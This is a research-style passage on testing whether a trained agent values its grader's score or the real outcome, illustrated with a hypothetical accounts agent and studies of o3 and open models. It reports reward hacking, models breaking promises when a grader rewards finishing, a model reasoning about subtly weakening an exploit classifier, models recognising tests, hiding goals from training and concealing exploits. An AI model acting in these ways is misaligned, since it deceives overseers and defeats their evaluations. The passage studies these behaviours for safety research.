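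The model's starting point may therefore determine which concern it learns. *The behavioral selection model* notes that the motives a developer intends could have an advantage because training makes them prominent. The accounts agent's instructions presumably tell it to keep customers and don't mention the manager's forecasts. The paper also suggests that habits may be enough, without a goal, if developers use only a few kinds of reward. A routine job such as answering complaints seems a good candidate for this. Habits can still turn into a goal later. Carlsmith describes how a model with a tangle of impulses might reflect on them and conclude that it really wants some long-term result, although he doubts that difficult work requires such reflection.

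### Agents that aim at evaluations

Another criticism applies to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the developer tries to make the first part want high grades. The critic gives the example of a mother who could make her child want either to work hard or to do whatever she would judge to be hard work. Only the second desire gives the child a reason to look for ways to fool her.

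Similarly, wanting the manager to predict a renewal is a different goal from wanting the customer to renew, not an approximation of it. The more plans an agent compares to find the highest forecast, the more likely it is to find one that fools the manager, as with the false closing notes.

This criticism is about what an agent wants, so it isn't a reason to avoid grades in training. A developer can use forecasts to shape an agent that never thinks about them. An agent that drafts only a few plans doesn't entirely avoid the problem either, because training favoured the kinds of plan that earned high forecasts. The search for the manager's mistakes may have happened during training, before the agent wrote its first draft.

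An agent that wants only a high score can also be useful. Carlsmith imagines asking one for a plan to make a billion dollars legally within a year. If the developer can recognise a good next step, even one they couldn't have thought of, the agent's best way to earn reward tonight is to propose steps that would really make the money. It therefore plans a year ahead even though it cares only about tonight's score. If the agent can fool the developer, it will probably propose plans that look good but don't work. The accounts agent's long-range planning is therefore weak evidence that it values renewals.

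### Tonight's score or every score

A score-seeking agent can also have a goal that extends beyond the episode. It might seek only the reward that will reinforce its current actions, or high rewards for every copy of the same model, including copies that start work tomorrow.

Redwood Research defines an episode for this purpose as the set of actions that share a reward. Suppose each copy of an agent handles one customer's case, the developer scores each case separately, and staff can phone only five customers a day. A copy that seeks reward only on its own episode will claim a call for its customer even if another copy's customer needs it more, whereas one that seeks reward across all episodes will give up the call and accept a lower score on its own.

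Language models are initially inclined toward the broader goal of earning reward across episodes, because the texts they learn from usually refer to an AI system by one name, as a single entity. Training then works against this goal wherever helping another episode reduces reward in the present one. For instance, developers sometimes reward a model separately for confessing to misconduct in an earlier task. A model that wanted to protect its future rewards might conceal a trick so that it could use it again, and would lose the reward for confessing. The broader goal can survive if episodes rarely interact, because training then puts little pressure on it, or if the model hides the goal during training to avoid being modified.

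One tentative estimate from 2026 puts 55% on near-future reward-seeking models wanting reward only on the current episode, 25% on their wanting reward beyond the episode and protecting that goal from training, and 20% on their wanting it but not protecting it. The main reasons for favouring the first possibility are that near-future models will probably be bad at protecting their goals, that their sense of self seems easy to change, and that some episodes will interact.

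These figures assume that a model already seeks reward, so they don't show whether the accounts agent would value renewals, closed complaints or nothing in particular. They do imply that a one-day episode doesn't guarantee a one-day goal, even for an agent that cares only about its score. Copies of the accounts agent that share customers would interact constantly, which should favour the narrower goal if the developer scores each copy separately. That pressure disappears if all the copies receive one shared score, because they then belong to the same episode.

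## Testing what a trained agent cares about

To find out what the accounts agent has learned to value, a developer has to put it in situations where its possible goals would lead to different actions, and such situations rarely arise in ordinary work.

In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in 2022 on CoinRun, a simple video game, and it learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, so both goals led to the same moves and the same reward (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). If someone moves the coin, an agent that wants it will turn back for it, while one that has learned to run right will go past.

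The result of such a test can depend on when during training the developer runs it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of attempts and at a random location in the rest. The agent first learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and later learned to go straight to the cheese.

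More training fixed that mistake because the agent often got less reward when it headed for the corner. Similarly, more training on forecasts could correct an accounts agent whose only goal is to close complaints, since closing one badly sometimes lowers the forecast. That training can't correct an agent whose goal is high forecasts, because the forecast is the reward.

What stands out in an agent's surroundings can also affect what it learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. They suggest that salient features influenced the agents' behaviour there. This may help the developer of the accounts agent, whose instructions mention renewals but not forecasts.

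### A two-by-two test

Suppose the company introduces an optional step of sending the customer a one-page summary of the day's work. The agent has never sent a summary, so it has no habits about them. The developer gives it evidence about whether summaries raise the manager's forecast and whether they raise the real renewal rate. Each effect, where it exists, is 5 percentage points, so the agent has no reason to favor one for its size.

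The agent then handles 300 cases under each combination of facts. These invented figures show how often it sends the summary:

| | Summaries raise renewals | Summaries don't raise renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries raise the forecast | 90% | 70% |
| Summaries don't raise the forecast | 40% | 20% |

The effect of the forecast is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 80 − 30 = 50 points. The effect of renewals is the difference between the column averages, or 65 − 45 = 20 points. Each effect has a standard error of at most 2.9 points. This agent responds to both, but more to the forecast.

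Other patterns would support other conclusions, though each has a rival explanation:

| Sending rate depends on | Goal it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast only | The score | The agent doubts the evidence about renewals and trusts the manager's judgment |
| Renewals only | The outcome | The agent has recognised the test and is choosing what it thinks the developer wants to see |
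| Both | A mixture | The agent remembers only one of the two facts in each case |
| Neither | Habits, or another goal such as closing complaints | The agent never took in the facts |

The top-right and bottom-left cells are the most informative because the score and the outcome conflict there. The other two cells are a check. If the agent sends no more summaries when they help both the score and the outcome than when they help neither, the developer can't conclude much from the cells where the two conflict.

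Even a large effect of renewals wouldn't show why the agent values them. It might value customer satisfaction or just signed contracts. The developer would need another test to distinguish these, such as checking whether the agent would choose a summary that raises renewals by making the cancellation terms harder to find.

### How far ahead the concern reaches

The same approach can measure time preferences. The developer keeps the forecast fixed and varies when the benefit arrives. If the agent is indifferent between 6 renewals this month and 8 a year from now, its implied discount factor is 6/8, or 0.75 a year. If it discounts at a steady rate, it should also be indifferent between 6 renewals now and about 10.7 in two years, since 10.7 × 0.75² ≈ 6. If it instead gives full weight to benefits up to next March and none to later ones, it probably cares only about outcomes within the current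 contract.

The developer should state how certain each benefit is, since an agent may reject a distant gain only because it seems unlikely to arrive. Building these choices into the agent's work is also better than asking whether it would prefer $100 today or $130 next year. A language model's training data includes a great deal about how people answer such questions, and its answer may have little to do with how it handles customers.

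There is little evidence that language models try to influence results that arrive after their own episode. In one published transcript, a model was asked to write a prompt for a classifier that detects reward exploits. It reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly, although nobody would apply the classifier to that task. The researchers had trained the model to exploit rewards, so the case doesn't show that ordinary training makes models care about later results.

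### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

The two-by-two test works only if the agent believes the facts. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed models' beliefs by further training. They used several versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Their procedure was:

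1. Choose a feature of code that is a matter of taste, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
2. Generate thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Generate a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, never how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate an example.
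4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

If $R$ is the rate of comprehensions, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader prefers them, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer them, grader doesn't})$$

The gaps compare the two conflict cells of the two-by-two test, with users' wishes in place of renewals. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the user. The researchers averaged the gaps in log-odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

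They needed the conflict because teaching models about one authority at a time had caused a problem in their early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and used comprehensions. The accounts agent would be even more likely to make this kind of inference, because an experienced manager's forecast is normally good evidence about renewals. If the agent learns only that summaries raise the forecast, it could reasonably conclude that summaries help keep customers.

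Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the intended target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The unmodified model already leaned that way, and the training to please users had worked least well.

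They then tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of programming tasks. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, the leadership or European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed much less between versions, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but weaker and mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks.

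The promise task also gave the most striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its work only by using that tool. This time, in one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
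|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before training on any documents. It may already have assumed that graders want the task finished. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that tempted it to falsify a report.

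Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to edit the tests. On short Python problems, this copy shifted toward the grader's taste in comprehensions by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. With Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose only from 2 points in the unmodified model to 15 in the trained copy. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger shifts suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

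These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader's wishes, but the o3 trend comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may produce less of this behaviour than o3's did. The test itself could also explain the null result, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that on a new model it would be hard to tell whether reward-seeking was absent or the test was poorly set up.

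The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Most of the tasks were short, so the results may not carry over to an agent that manages customers for a whole day.

### Why training might spread concern for the grader

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

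A simple count shows why. Suppose training consists of 10,000 rollouts, and the model reasons about its grader in 1% of them. It also has a trick for each type of task, which it uses in 10% of the rollouts of that type. The numbers of rollouts in which training could reinforce each are:

| Types of task | Each trick | Reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

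With one type of task, a trick specific to that task gets ten times as many chances as reasoning about the grader, but with 100 types, reasoning about the grader gets ten times as many as any single trick. Variety also favours arithmetic and careful planning for the same reason, so it doesn't select only for concern about the grader.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* also shows that the rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more variety it takes for that reasoning to become dominant. The relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

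Apollo Research reports checking its framework in several training set-ups, but showing that the framework can account for changes in traits doesn't test this prediction. Testing it would require training copies of one model on either one type of task or a hundred, with the same number of rollouts, and then running the contrastive test on both. The o3 results can't settle the question, because the later versions had received more training and the study didn't vary the diversity of that training.

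A developer can also track a trait during training with a test that takes far fewer resources. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in each prompt. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure the suggestions' influence, they gave the model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong suggestion. If it chose answer D 30% of the time when D was suggested and 10% when B was, the influence would be 20 percentage points. They repeated this test every five updates, and the changes in influence closely matched what they calculated from the Price equation.

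The developer of the accounts agent could give the agent the same complaint twice, changing only a note about which kind of email the manager likes. Comparing the replies would show how much the agent follows the manager's taste, and repeating the test every week would show whether training was strengthening that tendency. But the note puts the manager's preference in the prompt, and the agent may guess why it is there.

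### Agents that recognise the test

When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's and users' conflicting preferences in the prompt, some models recognized the test. One chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote code the way users wanted. All three choices look like loyalty to users or developers, but at least the first was an attempt to please a grader.

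A prompt stating that summaries raise forecasts but don't help customers would probably arouse the same suspicion. Putting the evidence in old company records that the agent reads while working would be more natural. Even then, a model that thinks constantly about evaluation may still suspect a test. A researcher who examined one model before its alignment training found that almost any mention of reward set off layers of guesses about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted, and its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

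Beliefs taught through documents are harder to recognise as part of a test. Højmark and colleagues searched their models' attempts and found no clear case of a model doubting what it had been taught. They are unsure whether this will last, since a more capable model might notice that someone had changed its beliefs and then hide its real preferences.

### Beliefs that do not hold

A model can repeat a taught fact when asked and still not use it in its work. This happened often in Højmark and colleagues' early experiments. They made the facts more prominent by training on the documents without mixing in ordinary text, but the models still rarely recalled them on some tasks.

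For the accounts agent, the developer could ask separate copies to estimate each customer's chance of renewing and the manager's forecast, with and without a summary. If the copies estimate that summaries raise both, the agent does not face the conflict the developer intended, and its choice is weak evidence about its goal.

Training on the documents may also change more than the intended belief. Comparing the retrained copy with the original on unrelated work would help detect this, but Højmark and colleagues did not make that comparison broadly.

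### What a model says and what it does

Asking the accounts agent whether it cares about customers is the easiest test and probably the weakest, because training could teach it to give the answer the manager likes. Reading its private reasoning is more useful but would miss some reward-seeking. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

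Anthropic has looked for such thoughts inside its models, according to Højmark and colleagues. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, and found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

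That intervention is stronger evidence than a probe alone. The decoders that read OpenAI Five's memory could predict events the agent didn't want, so finding a forecast inside the accounts agent wouldn't show that the agent was trying to raise it. If suppressing the forecast changed the agent's behavior, but suppressing its estimate of renewal didn't, the developer would have good reason to think the agent was pursuing the score.

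The two estimates would be hard to separate using ordinary logs, where high forecasts usually accompany high chances of renewal. A probe trained on those logs could detect either estimate. The developer should instead train the probes on all four cells of the two-by-two test, where the forecast and the chance of renewal vary independently.

Probes can also become outdated as the model changes. In full, the Price equation for a trait with average level $T$ is

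$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is the trait score of a response, and $\omega$ is how much more likely the updated model is to give that response than the old one. The first term covers changes in how common each response is, and the second covers changes in the score of the same response, which can happen when the network starts to represent the trait differently. A probe reading could therefore rise because the representation changed, even if the agent's concern for forecasts did not. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by freezing the part of the network they were reading, but a developer who trains the whole model would have to refit and recheck the probes.

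### An experiment on forecasts of late outcomes

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent on forecasts of late outcomes and then tested whether the agent tries to get a good forecast or a good outcome. The grader in the o3 documents judges code and conduct, and its verdict isn't a proxy for an event months later.

A simulator would make the experiment practical, because a simulated year can pass in hours. For example, researchers could train three copies of one model in the simulated produce wholesaler that Bansal and colleagues built. One copy would learn from end-of-quarter profit, one from an accurate forecast of that profit, and one from a forecast with known errors. The researchers would then run the two-by-two test on the original model and all three copies, using situations not included in the training.

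If the copy trained on flawed forecasts responded to the forecast much more than the copy trained on accurate ones, this would support the argument that training rewards score-seeking because the score contains errors. If both responded equally, and more than the original model did, training on forecasts would seem to teach concern for the score even when the score is accurate. With 300 cases in each cell, the difference between two copies' forecast effects would have a standard error of about 4 points.

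The researchers should also include an agent whose goal they already know, to check that the two-by-two test can detect score-seeking. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a model that exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. They built it for testing methods of this kind, and the researchers could adapt a version to the wholesaler. If the test didn't detect score-seeking in that agent, a similar result for the others would be very weak evidence that they don't seek the score.
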